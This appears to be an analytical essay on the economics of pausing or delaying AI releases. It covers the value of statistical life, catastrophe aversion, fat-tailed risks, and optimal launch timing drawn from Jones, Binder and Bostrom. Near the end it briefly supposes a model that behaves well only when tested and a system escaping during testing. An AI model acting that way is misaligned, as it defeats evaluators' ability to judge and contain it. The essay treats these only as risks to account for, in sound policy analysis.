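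The assumed economic benefit of 2 percent of GDP is probably generous for a single model. It is more than three times what Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate all AI tools are worth to American consumers, though employers gain too. A smaller benefit would strengthen the case for the pause. The essay *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds non-AI economic growth to Jones's earlier model and finds that this growth also weakens the case for accepting high risks.

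The size of the health gain affects the answer far more. With the original risks, the answer changes from the pause to the hold when the model would cut mortality by about 20 percent, and from the hold to staged release at about 72 percent. With risks a tenth as large, these thresholds fall to 0.3 percent and 5.5 percent. A government that thinks the catastrophe risk is small therefore needs a fairly precise estimate of how many lives the model would save, and nobody has one. Even a 10 percent cut in mortality would save about 300,000 Americans a year.

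These results count every death equally, as EPA does. Jones instead values a life less when the person has fewer years left. Under that approach, if a person who dies of illness loses 10 years on average and a person who dies in a catastrophe loses 40, the health gain counts for a quarter as much. A benefit-year of a model that halves mortality is then worth 0.13 points instead of 0.467, and the best option changes back from the hold to the pause.

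That adjustment would be wrong for the rejuvenation treatments that Bostrom expects from superintelligence, because people of any age who died just before the treatments arrived would lose centuries of life. Counting every death equally would be roughly right, and the stronger health case for the hold would return, but only if holding back one model delayed those treatments.

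## Valuing risks that are rare, severe and poorly known

The example with four options valued every percentage point of risk at the same price, $100,000 per person. That price comes from small risks that people face separately, such as those of a dangerous job. The risk of an AI catastrophe could be large, a catastrophe would strike everyone together, and nobody knows how likely it is.

### From small risks to large ones

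The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the price people put on a small change in their risk of death, and it doesn't scale up to large risks. At the rate implied by paying $10,000 to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, a person would pay $5 million to remove a 50 percent risk. Few people have $5 million, and most would also refuse $5 million to take on such a risk. People who pay for safety have less money left for each further reduction in risk, while people who accept danger for money become richer, so each extra dollar means less to them.

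Utility curvature determines how fast the price changes. For a coefficient of 2, Jones uses a utility function in which a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's American average and death counts as zero. A year is therefore worth 6 today. The largest share x of lifelong consumption that a person would give up to remove a risk p satisfies

7 − 1/(1 − x) = 6 × (1 − p),

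and the smallest raise y that would persuade them to accept the risk satisfies

(1 − p) × (7 − 1/(1 + y)) = 6.

The table gives the results as percentages of lifelong consumption.

| Risk of death | VSL scaled up | Most a person would pay to remove it | Least a person would accept to take it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 percent | 6 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 percent | 60 | 38 | 200 |
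| 20 percent | 120 | 55 | No amount is enough |

Scaling up the ordinary value of a statistical life (VSL) gives an error of less than a tenth for a 1 percent risk. For a 10 percent risk, it overstates what people would pay by more than half and understates the compensation they would need by a factor of three. Defenders of the ordinary VSL can fairly reply that a three-month hold on one model probably changes the risk by a percentage point or less. The error becomes serious for policies that might avoid a risk of tens of percentage points, as in the AI Futures Project's example.

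At that scale, the value of a hold also depends on whether the public has a right to safety or the developer has a right to release. If the public has a right to safety, a developer that releases a dangerous model has to justify the risk against the compensation people would demand for accepting it. If the developer has a right to release, the hold is valued at what the public would pay for it, which is much less than the compensation they would demand.

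### One disaster or many separate deaths

Jones's calculation gives the certain death of a tenth of the population the same weight as a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He notes that many people feel the two are different, which could justify stricter limits.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares three dangers. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third will certainly kill 200. Each has an expected death toll of 200, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis values their removal equally. Sunstein would deal with the first before the others, because he thinks that losing most of a country is far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

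Most people who answer surveys disagree with him, at least about smaller disasters. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines catastrophe aversion as preferring the option with the smaller spread of possible death tolls when the expected number of deaths is the same. Of the 19 results it reviews, three point to catastrophe aversion, 13 point the other way and three are mixed. In one study of 222 people, 20 percent thought 25 to 30 deaths in a single London Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67 percent thought the opposite.

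Fairness explains part of this. In another study, 53 people had to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could leave everyone with a 10 percent chance of dying, or protect half better and leave the other half with a 15 percent chance. All but one chose equal treatment, even though it makes very high death tolls slightly more likely. People also struggle to feel the difference between large numbers of deaths.

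These surveys are a poor guide to valuing extinction risk. Their questions were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 people. The wording could also reverse the answers. In a problem about a disease threatening 600 people, 72 percent of respondents chose the certain outcome when the question described lives saved, but 78 percent chose the gamble when it described deaths.

The weakness is obvious when we extrapolate from road accidents to the deaths of 8 billion people, because a small change in one exponent would then determine the policy. If d deaths together are as bad as d^γ separate deaths, then γ = 1 gives ordinary cost-benefit analysis. One of the road-safety studies in the review estimated γ at 0.84, which would count each of the 8 billion deaths as about one thirty-eighth of a separate death. A γ of 1.2 would count each as about 96 separate deaths.

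Some European regulators build in extra aversion to catastrophes by requiring accidents that kill ten times as many people to be more than ten times as rare. Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits have no solid theoretical basis. Better reasons to treat extinction as worse than the sum of its deaths are that nobody would be left to rebuild and nobody would be born afterwards. A government that gives weight to future people should count them openly and not also add an unexplained multiplier for catastrophe, which could count them twice.

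### How curvature limits the gamble

Jones's figures for acceptable risk, one in three at curvature 1 and 4 percent at curvature 2, depend on whether utility has an upper limit. At curvature 2, the value of a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today. That value is 6 today and can never exceed 7 however much consumption grows, so growth can raise it by at most a sixth. At curvature 1 there is no limit, and enough growth can make up for almost any risk.

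Jones uses his second model to find the highest one-time extinction risk that society should accept in return for permanently faster growth. He assumes that without AI, consumption grows 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. He also includes a "singularity", in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

| Curvature | Growth of 10 percent | Growth of 10 percent and half the mortality | Singularity | Singularity and half the mortality |
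|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 percent | 57 percent | 93 percent | 95 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 29 percent | 7.1 percent | 30 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent | 2.6 percent | 27 percent |

At a curvature of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little extra risk, but halving mortality raises the acceptable risk to more than a quarter. Jones discounts future years by 1 percent for impatience, net of births, and by another 1 percent for mortality, so the years ahead add up to 1/0.02, or 50. Halving mortality raises the sum to 1/0.015, or about 67. Society could lose a quarter of that larger total and still be as well off, before counting any growth. The utility gained from longer lives also isn't capped as it is for wealth, because an extra year of life is worth as much as any other.

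A modest disagreement about how much AI will reduce mortality can matter more than a tenfold disagreement about economic growth. With a utility curvature of 2 and growth of 10 percent, cutting mortality by a tenth roughly doubles the acceptable risk, from 4.9 to 9.7 percent.

A critic can object that nobody knows humanity's curvature, and that estimates from individual choices about income may not apply to extinction. Jones leans towards values above 1 partly because at 1 or below, society would accept any risk short of certain extinction for a singularity, which he finds unappealing. That is a reasonable argument against low values, but it does not show that 2 is right. Even if everyone had a curvature of 2, people with different levels of consumption would accept different risks. For growth of 10 percent a year, someone with average American consumption would accept an extinction risk of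 up to 1.7 percent a year, someone with half as much up to 4 percent, and someone with twice as much only 0.8 percent. A pause that suits rich countries may therefore be too strict for people in poor ones.

The model also compares using AI now with never using it. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until safety work can't reduce the risk any further, and Tom Houlden's extension of the model adds that option. A cutoff of 29 percent means that using AI at a risk below that level is better than never using it, but not that society should accept such a risk today if it could have the same medicines a few years later at a risk of 5 percent.

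### Why two similar models disagree by a factor of thousands

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner tolerate far less risk in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They assume AI raises growth to 30 percent a year and discount the future at 3 percent. The highest immediate extinction risk they accept is 45 percent at curvature 1, 0.28 percent at 1.5 (the value they consider realistic), and about 0.001 percent at 2.

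Most of the gap with Jones comes from the value of a year of life. Jones sets it at six years of consumption at every curvature, to match the VSL. Growiec and Prettner instead measure consumption in multiples of what a person needs to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. If the average person consumes $40,000 a year, subsistence would cost less than a dollar a year. The last column of the table keeps their growth and discount rates but uses Jones's value of life.

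| Curvature | Acceptable risk in *The Economics of p(doom)* | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Acceptable risk if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 percent | 11 | 59 percent |
| 1.5 | 0.28 percent | 430 | 16 percent |
| 2 | 0.001 percent | 47,000 | 8 percent |

At curvature 2, a year of life would be worth almost $2 billion, and nobody behaves as if it were. Growiec and Prettner have a partial defence, which is that reproduction can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction, so humanity may have reason to fear extinction more than people fear their own deaths. That could justify a value above six, but they offer no evidence for a value in the hundreds or thousands. Their near-zero tolerance is therefore weak support for a very strict pause.

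The estimates of what safety is worth are more credible because they use curvature 1, where the implied value of life is plausible. To remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, society would give up 87.5 percent of its consumption every year, forever. Because the economy in the model grows by 30 percent a year, this sacrifice is equivalent to being about seven years behind on the same path, though people would have to live on an eighth of today's consumption at the start. A society that expects such growth should be willing to give up a great deal for safety, but one that expects ordinary growth should not take the 87.5 percent literally.

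### When the expected loss has no limit

So far, the worst outcome has had a finite value. Writing about climate change in 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that in some cases the expected loss has no limit, which he called the dismal theorem. Rheinberger and Treich summarise him as concluding that cost-benefit analysis cannot assess fat-tailed risks, where the probability of a loss falls slowly as its size grows.

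An invented example shows how this happens. A loss of $1 trillion has a 1 percent chance, which adds $10 billion to the expected loss. Larger losses of $2 trillion, $4 trillion, $8 trillion and so on are also possible, and each doubling multiplies the probability by r. The expected loss is

$10 billion × (1 + 2r + (2r)² + (2r)³ + …).

If r is a quarter, each term is half the one before, and the sum is $20 billion. If r is a half, every term is $10 billion, so the sum grows without limit. The table shows what happens if the loss is capped.

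| Probability after each doubling of the loss | Loss capped at about $1 quadrillion | Loss capped at about $1 quintillion | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as high | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Half as high | $110 billion | $210 billion | Unlimited |
| Two thirds as high | $680 billion | $12.6 trillion | Unlimited |

Weitzman derived the fat tail from our ignorance of how widely losses vary. If losses follow a bell curve and we know its spread, extreme losses are so improbable that they hardly matter. But if we have to estimate the spread from a few observations, we must allow for the chance that it is much larger, which makes extreme losses far more probable. He combined this with a utility function that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. At curvature 2, with utility of −1/c, each halving of consumption doubles the loss, as in the example. If each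 halving is at least half as likely as the one before, society should give up almost everything to reduce the danger slightly.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem needs both a fat enough tail and an unlimited loss of utility. The second condition is hard to believe, because it implies that people would give up nearly all they own to avoid the tiniest chance of losing everything, yet people accept a small risk of death whenever they cross a street. Giving the worst outcome any finite utility removes the infinity, and Jones does this by setting the utility of death to zero.

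Raising the cap a thousandfold makes no difference to the expected loss in the table's first row, but increases it about eighteenfold in the last. Weitzman could therefore reply that a government facing a fat-tailed risk has only replaced an infinite answer with one that depends on a cap nobody can measure.

If only living people count, extinction sets a natural upper limit on the possible loss from AI. At $10 million each, 8 billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion. Rheinberger and Treich report that the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner valued preventing extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion, using 12 billion people and $28 million per life. He chose the high value per life to reflect the horror of extinction. The two figures differ by a factor of about four, which is small next to the disagreement over AI's probability of causing extinction.

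### Several catastrophes at once

A government that considers a pause also faces pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed why it can be a mistake to assess each danger separately and pay for every measure whose benefit exceeds its cost. They took seven dangers, each of which would destroy part of everyone's consumption, and made rough assumptions about how often each occurs, how bad it is and what share of consumption people would have to give up permanently to eliminate it.

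The table uses their figures for curvature 2, as percentages of consumption. The last column shows how much eliminating a danger is worth when the government also eliminates the best of the others.

| Danger | Worth by itself | Cost | Worth alongside the best of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely deadly virus | 15.9 | 2 | 13.0 |
| Nuclear terrorism | 8.6 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Floods | 6.1 | 2 | 4.5 |
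| Storms | 5.1 | 2 | 3.7 |
| Climate change | 4.8 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Bioterrorism | 4.7 | 3 | 3.4 |
| Earthquakes | 1.1 | 1 | 0.8 |

Averting any one of the seven dangers is worth the cost when it is considered alone. But the best plan averts only five, because averting climate change and earthquakes as well would then be worth less than it costs. The values of averting each danger separately add up to about 46 percent of consumption, while averting all seven together is worth only 34 percent. Each danger averted makes people richer in the future, so later losses hurt them less compared with what they must give up today.

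This result is of little use for climate policy, because it depends on the assumed cost of 4 percent, and climate change returns to the list at a higher curvature. It also hardly affects small measures. A three-month hold that costs $12 billion is about 0.04 percent of American GDP, so a government can judge it separately. If a pause cut consumption by several percent for decades, the government would have to weigh it against the other items on the list.

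By contrast, reducing one extinction risk, such as that from biology, can make it more valuable to reduce the risk from AI. If AI has a 10 percent chance of ending humanity and another danger has an independent 50 percent chance, removing the AI risk raises the chance of survival from 45 to 50 percent. If the other danger were already gone, removing the AI risk would raise it from 90 to 100 percent, a gain twice as large. Growiec and Prettner point out that AI may also change the other dangers, for example by designing vaccines or pathogens. Estimates of the risk a pause avoids should include both effects.

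### Choosing without a probability

All these methods need a probability, but the developer with the finished model may not have one it trusts. Some decision rules don't use one. In this invented example, the developer's model turns out to be either harmless or dangerous, and the table shows the total loss to society in billions of dollars.

| Option | Loss if the model is harmless | Loss if the model is dangerous |
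|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 1,000 |
| Staged release | 30 | 500 |
| One-year hold | 150 | 300 |
| Three-year pause | 250 | 250 |

Someone who puts the chance of danger at 2 percent and wants to minimise expected loss would choose full release. Its expected loss is $20 billion, compared with $39 billion for staged release and far more for the stricter options.

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst losses are $1,000 billion for full release, $500 billion for staged release, $300 billion for the one-year hold and $250 billion for the three-year pause, so the pause is best by this rule. Minimax regret means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much more an option loses than the best option in the same circumstances. The pause loses $250 billion more than full release if the model is harmless, while full release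 loses $750 billion more than the pause if the model is dangerous. The largest regrets are $750 billion for full release, $250 billion for staged release, $150 billion for the hold and $250 billion for the pause, so the hold is best by minimax regret.

Sunstein's catastrophic harm precautionary principle uses probabilities where they exist but gives extra weight to catastrophic losses. He gives no formula for that weight, and the factor of five used here is invented. If the developer multiplies the harm from a dangerous model by five and leaves forgone benefits unweighted, staged release is best, with a weighted expected loss of $77 billion, compared with $100 billion for full release, $165 billion for the hold and $250 billion for the pause. When probabilities are truly unknown, Sunstein allows eliminating the worst case, but only after considering what the precaution costs.

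The four rules lead to four different levels of strictness for the same model. Maximin seems the most cautious, but it would lead to the pause even if the chance of danger were one in a billion. Its result also depends on which dangers are listed. Suppose the developer adds a third possibility, that delay is dangerous because a pandemic arrives that the model would have helped to stop. The losses in that case are 0 for full release, 60 for staged release, 400 for the hold and 1,200 for the pause. Maximin now leads to the one-year hold and minimax regret to staged release. Both rules favour strictness when a person considers only AI disasters, largely because the danger of delay is left out.

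Few decisions about AI have to be made in complete ignorance. A developer that believes the chance of danger is between 0.1 and 10 percent can choose the option with the lowest expected loss at 10 percent. That option is staged release, with an expected loss of $77 billion, compared with $100 billion for full release and $165 billion for the hold. This approach is cautious without treating every imaginable disaster as certain. But anyone who can widen the range can sway the choice, so the developer has to justify its upper end.

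### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the three-month hold must reduce its probability by 0.12 percentage points to break even. If the loss is $80 quadrillion, a reduction of one in 6.7 million is enough, and Posner's figure lowers that to one in 28 million. No test can detect a reduction that small, and almost anyone can think of a way a hold might produce one.

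The same reasoning works against a hold. Holding the model back might make a pandemic slightly deadlier or let a more reckless developer take the lead, and a one-in-10-million chance that this ends humanity would cancel the benefit. If both sides can invent tiny effects, the result depends on which side can imagine more of them. A developer should therefore look for evidence about the net effect, such as a specific weakness that defenders would repair during the hold, and give little weight to effects that could just as easily go either way.

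Ignoring every risk whose probability is below some threshold fails when small risks add up. A thousand independent releases that each carry a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe carry a combined chance of about 1 percent. A regulator that dismissed the risk of each release would accept a combined risk that it would have refused. The threshold would have to apply to the whole programme of releases, and it would have to exclude risks that have no supporting evidence, not risks that are merely small. An asteroid impact, for example, is very unlikely in any year, but astronomers have good grounds for estimating its probability.

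### People not yet born

Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, but discounting can give most of those people almost no weight. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, everything that happens more than 196 years from now has 0.28 percent of the total weight. In the same setting, at curvature 1.5, Growiec and Prettner find that society should accept rapid growth that is certain to end in extinction, as long as the extinction comes at least 196 years after AI takes over.

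Giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable extinction risk. In Jones's singularity scenario with curvature 2, a low enough discount rate reduces that risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI leaves mortality unchanged, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves mortality. The model keeps the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and the extra people dominate the result. Jones also tries a version with a fixed number of births, in which doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

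These results again assume that society must take AI now or never. If it can wait, counting future people strongly favors patience. Suppose that AI would bring rejuvenation and that humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years. A ten-year delay loses at most 0.1 percent of that future, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points. But about 9 percent of people alive today would die during the delay. If AI would have saved them all, someone who counts only people alive today would need the delay to lower the risk by about 9 points, or 90 times as much.

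Valuing a risk only by its effect on living people ignores our descendants, and most of us think it would be wrong to leave them a ruined planet. But giving equal weight to every possible person leads to conclusions that few accept, such as that we should make large sacrifices today for a tiny improvement in the odds of a vast future population.

A related argument for extreme caution holds that a decision-maker should respect the risk attitudes of everyone affected and give more weight to the most risk averse. This could even imply that people should hasten extinction to rule out a terrible future. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) reject that conclusion in *Risk, non-identity, and extinction*. They doubt that other people's attitudes to risk should count at all, and they use a version of the non-identity problem, which arises because our choices affect who will be born. A pause would change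 when people meet and have children, so different people would be born, and the developer would have no fixed group of future people whose caution it could respect.

### Finding the assumption that changes the answer

A decision-maker can learn a good deal without settling these disputes by finding the probabilities of danger at which the best option changes. In the four-option payoff example, someone who minimises expected loss should choose full release if the chance of danger is below 5.7 percent, staged release up to 37.5 percent, the one-year hold up to 67 percent and the pause above that. Staged release is best at both 10 and 30 percent, so the developer doesn't need to decide between those estimates. If the developer gives catastrophic harm five times the weight, the threshold for staged release falls from 5.7 to 1.1 percent. Only someone whose estimate lies between those two numbers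 needs to settle the weight on catastrophe before choosing between full and staged release.

The same test shows which research would help. Suppose a government believes that advanced AI would bring growth of 10 percent a year and a one-time extinction risk of 10 percent. In Jones's model, it should go ahead at a curvature close to 1 even without health gains. At curvature 2 it should go ahead only if AI cuts mortality by at least 11 percent, and at curvature 3 by at least 17 percent. If the government has ruled out values near 1, choosing between 2 and 3 matters only when the expected cut lies between 11 and 17 percent. Research on whether AI can cut mortality by 5 percent or by 30 percent would be more useful to it.

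Changing one assumption at a time can miss combinations that matter. For example, a lower extinction risk and a larger health gain might change a government's decision together but not separately. The government should also test a few complete sets of beliefs that real people hold, such as a high risk with large medical gains, or a low risk with small ones. If staged release is best or nearly best under most of them, the case for it does not depend on a single disputed number. If the best option ranges from full release to a long pause, the government can at least publish the break-even values so that both sides know what evidence should change their minds.

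## Choosing how long to wait

The earlier examples compared holds of fixed lengths, such as six months and two years. The best length depends on how quickly waiting makes a launch safer and on what harm continues in the meantime. Most work on this question concerns superintelligence, which might kill everyone or cure most diseases, so the developer of a cyber-capable model has to adjust the results before using them.

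### The basic timing rule

Suppose that launching a system T years from now has a probability p(T) of killing everyone, and that safety work lowers p over time. Until the launch, people also face a yearly hazard m, which a successful launch would remove. Someone who wants to survive both the wait and the launch should choose the T that maximises

(1 − p(T)) × e^(−mT).

Waiting longer raises the first factor and lowers the second. The two effects balance when

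−p′(T) / (1 − p(T)) = m.

The left side is the proportional rise in the chance of a safe launch from waiting a little longer, and the right side is the chance of dying in that time. If p falls at a constant rate g, then −p′ equals g × p, and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p = m / (m + g).

In this example, m is 2.5 percent a year, or an average of 40 more years of life. The risk starts at 20 percent, so an immediate launch gives an 80 percent chance of survival.

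| Rate of safety progress (g) | Risk at which to launch | Best wait | Chance of surviving the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent a year | 20 percent | None | 80 percent |
| 30 percent a year | 7.7 percent | 3.2 years | 85 percent |
| 90 percent a year | 2.7 percent | 2.2 years | 92 percent |

These rates are continuous, so each day's progress reduces only the risk that is left. A rate of 90 percent therefore removes about 59 percent of the risk in a year.

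The best wait is longest when safety work reduces the launch risk at a rate of about 30 percent a year, and shorter when progress is slower or faster. At 10 percent, a year of work lowers the risk from 20 to 18.1 percent, but about 2.5 percent of people die during that year, so waiting gains nothing. At 90 percent, the risk falls below 3 percent in little more than two years, and reducing it further isn't worth the additional deaths.

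The exact launch date matters less than whether g is closer to 10 percent or to 30, and nobody has measured g. If g is 30 percent, launching at any time between two and five years from now keeps the chance of survival within one percentage point of its maximum. Gan assumes a rate of 8.3 percent a month for safety research, which corresponds to a g of about 100 percent a year.

### Individual deaths or human extinction

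Binder (2021) derived this rule for the survival of humanity in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. His m is the yearly chance that humanity dies out from something superintelligence could prevent, such as an attack with biological weapons. If m is 0.1 percent and the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, humanity should launch when the risk reaches about 1 percent. The risk takes about 30 years to fall that far from 20 percent. The first row of the table has the same starting risk and rate of safety progress but no wait, because it counts the ordinary deaths of people alive today.

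Binder points out that most decision-makers care more about their own survival than about humanity's, so they will accept more risk. Suppose a government puts its chance of being destroyed in a nuclear war at 1 percent a year. If it considers only itself, it should launch the AI once the risk falls to 9 percent. Sharing a safety technique could therefore backfire. If the technique lowered the risk from 20 to 8 percent, the government would launch at once, at eight times the risk humanity should accept. Without the technique, it would have waited about eight years. Sharing the technique does harm only if those years would have brought something better, such as an agreement to wait longer.

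A constant background hazard also implies that humanity should launch eventually, however dangerous the system is, because it will otherwise die out from something else. This conclusion depends on the assumptions that superintelligence would end the background danger and that nothing else would.

Binder also treats every success as equally good and leaves out outcomes worse than extinction. His condition identifies the best date only among nearby ones, so a much longer wait could be better if a breakthrough came later. The rule assumes that the launch happens all at once, that nobody else launches first and that the decision-maker knows both p and g.

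### Launching now, later or never

Bostrom counts the lives of existing people. He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He gives the average person 40 more years, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of just over 30. After a successful launch, rejuvenation would give them 1,400. A launch with risk x then lengthens the average life if

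(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent limit applies only if the alternative is never to launch. When it is possible to wait for safety work, Bostrom's formulas give a lower limit for launching immediately:

limit for launching now = now-or-never limit × (m + ρ) / (m + ρ + g),

where ρ is the discount rate. The table works out both limits.

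| Assumptions | Limit if it is now or never | Limit if waiting cuts the risk by 10 percent a year | Limit if waiting cuts the risk by 50 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only length of life counts | 97 percent | 19 percent | 3.4 percent |
| Future years discounted at 3 percent | 44 percent | 15 percent | 3.2 percent |
| Discounting, and life after launch twice as good | 72 percent | 25 percent | 5.3 percent |

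Being able to wait lowers the limit on acceptable risk far more than discounting does. Quoting the 97 percent figure as an acceptable risk is therefore a mistake, even if one accepts all of Bostrom's assumptions about longer life.

The same adjustment applies to the limit in Charles Jones's model, which allows a 29 percent extinction risk at curvature 2 when AI brings 10 percent growth and halves mortality. Tom Houlden's extension adds safety progress from pausing and from investment. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the formula lowers the limit from 29 percent to about 5 percent, using Jones's combined discount rate of 2 percent and ignoring economic growth during the wait.

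Bostrom calculates the best wait for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress. These are some of his results.

| Assumptions | 20 percent risk, falling 10 percent a year | 50 percent risk, falling 10 percent a year | 20 percent risk, falling 50 percent a year | 80 percent risk, falling 1 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only length of life counts | 8 months | 9.4 years | 2.6 years | 14 years |
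| Discounting at 3 percent | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 2.6 years | 76 years |
| Life after launch also twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 1.9 years | 27 years |
| Utility curvature of 0.26 as well | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 2.3 years | 32 years |

Two differences explain why the first entry is 8 months when the basic rule gave no wait. Bostrom's 10 percent is the share of the risk removed over a full year, which is slightly faster than a continuous rate of 10 percent. At that speed, the basic rule gives a wait of about 5 months. He also counts the years people live while they wait, which adds about 3 months.

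Discounting lengthens the wait in the second row because it greatly reduces the value of the extra centuries of life, most of which lie far in the future, but barely reduces the harm of dying soon. For a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years when superintelligence only makes life longer. The same increase shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years when life also becomes twice as good, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

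The quality of life after the launch has a limited effect on how long to wait, because a better future is also a stronger reason to make sure of reaching it. Even if that life were infinitely good, a person who discounts at 3 percent should not launch at a risk above 34 percent when waiting cuts that risk by 10 percent a year.

Curvature lengthens the wait by making people less willing to gamble with the years they already have. As Bostrom notes, few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately. Even so, the risk at the best launch date is high. With a curvature of 0.26 and a starting risk of 50 percent, the risk at launch is about 21 percent if safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year, and about 4 percent if it removes half each year.

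### A short pause once the system exists

A constant rate of safety progress is unrealistic, so Bostrom also models an early burst of work on the finished system, followed by slower progress as researchers run out of easy problems. In one scenario, AGI arrives in five years, and safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year until then. Once it arrives, the yearly rate jumps to 70 percent for 3.6 months, drops to 25 percent for a year and to 10 percent for five more years, and stays at 2 percent after that.

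The table shows the best length for a pause between the arrival of AGI and its launch. The last two columns use different numbers of deaths from ordinary causes during the pause.

| Risk today | Best pause | If medicine has already cut deaths to 1 in 1,400 a year | If the death rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 6 weeks | 3.6 months | None |
| 20 percent | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.6 months |
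| 50 percent | 1.3 years | 6.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 80 percent | 3.0 years | 6.3 years | 1.3 years |

In the second row, five years of earlier work lowers the risk from 20 to 11.8 percent before AGI arrives, and the pause then lowers it to 8.2 percent. Waiting another year would lower it to 6.2 percent, but more people would die in that year than the extra safety would be expected to save.

Several of these pauses last exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years, the points at which Bostrom assumed that progress would slow. If he had assumed fast progress to last eight months, many of them would probably last eight months. The table is therefore not evidence for a particular length, but it does support waiting while safety work is going quickly and launching once it slows, provided the remaining risk is not too high.

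Bostrom also lets the decision-maker speed up AGI development. If the risk today is 20 percent, the best plan in the same scenario is to get AGI immediately instead of in five years, then pause for 1.3 years. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It supports pausing deployment rather than development, because faster development brings both the burst of safety work and the medical benefits sooner.

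However, in the model, the finished system poses no danger until its launch. A real system might escape during testing, or someone might steal it, which would make its early arrival less attractive. A late pause can also raise total risk, as in Gan's model. Computing power left unused during a pause can speed up the restart.

### Letting test results set the date

These models assume that the decision-maker knows the starting risk, but in reality nobody does. Bostrom therefore adds a version in which the starting risk could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, all equally likely. Researchers run a safety test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a risk of r fails the test with probability r.

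If AGI is available now, the average of the seven risks is 50 percent at the start and 40 percent by the time of the first test. Passing that test lowers the average to 24 percent, because safe systems pass more often, and failing it raises the average to 64 percent. The best plan therefore sets a launch time for each sequence of test results.

Bostrom compares the best such policy with the best fixed date. The two cases here differ only in how fast safety work cuts the risk in the five years after the initial burst.

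| Yearly safety progress in those five years | Average wait, fixed date | Average wait, with tests | Average risk at launch, fixed date | Average risk at launch, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9 percent | 20.6 percent |
| 10 percent | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4 percent | 16.9 percent |

Testing makes people better off in both cases, raising the model's measure of utility by 3.6 percent in the first and 3.0 percent in the second. It mainly prevents launches of dangerous systems in the first case, while in the second it mainly avoids a six-year wait for a system that was fairly safe all along. The benefit of avoiding that wait outweighs a slightly higher average risk.

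The gains are small partly because the tests are weak. They can separate a terrible system from an acceptable one but rarely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. Better tests would be worth more and could also help researchers find what to fix. Tests would be worth less if a model behaved well only when being tested, because a pass would then be weak evidence of safety.

### Objections to Bostrom's models

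In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. But he also advises moving quickly towards AGI, so Haggstrom's reading is fair for development. It is less fair for deployment, where Bostrom's models often support a pause.

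*Existing people only.* Bostrom counts only the welfare of people now alive. On the forum LessWrong, where he posted the paper, one critic argued that this choice settles the answer in advance, and that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble humanity's survival on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not consider this view correct overall, but thinks it is worth including in a broader one. He added that governments do little for people who might live thousands of years from now. The critic answered that people alive today care about humanity's future, and that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste.

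Both have a point, since people seem to care about future generations but much less than about themselves. The timing rule can give weight to both concerns. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the rule recommends no wait for someone who counts only living people, 30 years for someone who counts only humanity's survival, and about six years for someone who weighs the two equally. Even a moderate concern for humanity's future can therefore justify a pause of several years that Bostrom's view would rule out.

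The case for an early launch is much weaker if people can live longer without superintelligence. One commenter complained that Bostrom examines this possibility only as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but says it has been slow so far. He also suggests that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he counts as another reason to pause late.

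Other commenters object that death is not the worst outcome, because whoever controls superintelligence might oppress everyone else forever. Including this possibility lowers the acceptable risk. In the now-or-never model, suppose half of all failures lead to lives that are as bad as the 1,400 years of life after a success are good. The highest acceptable risk of failure then falls from 97 to 65 percent.

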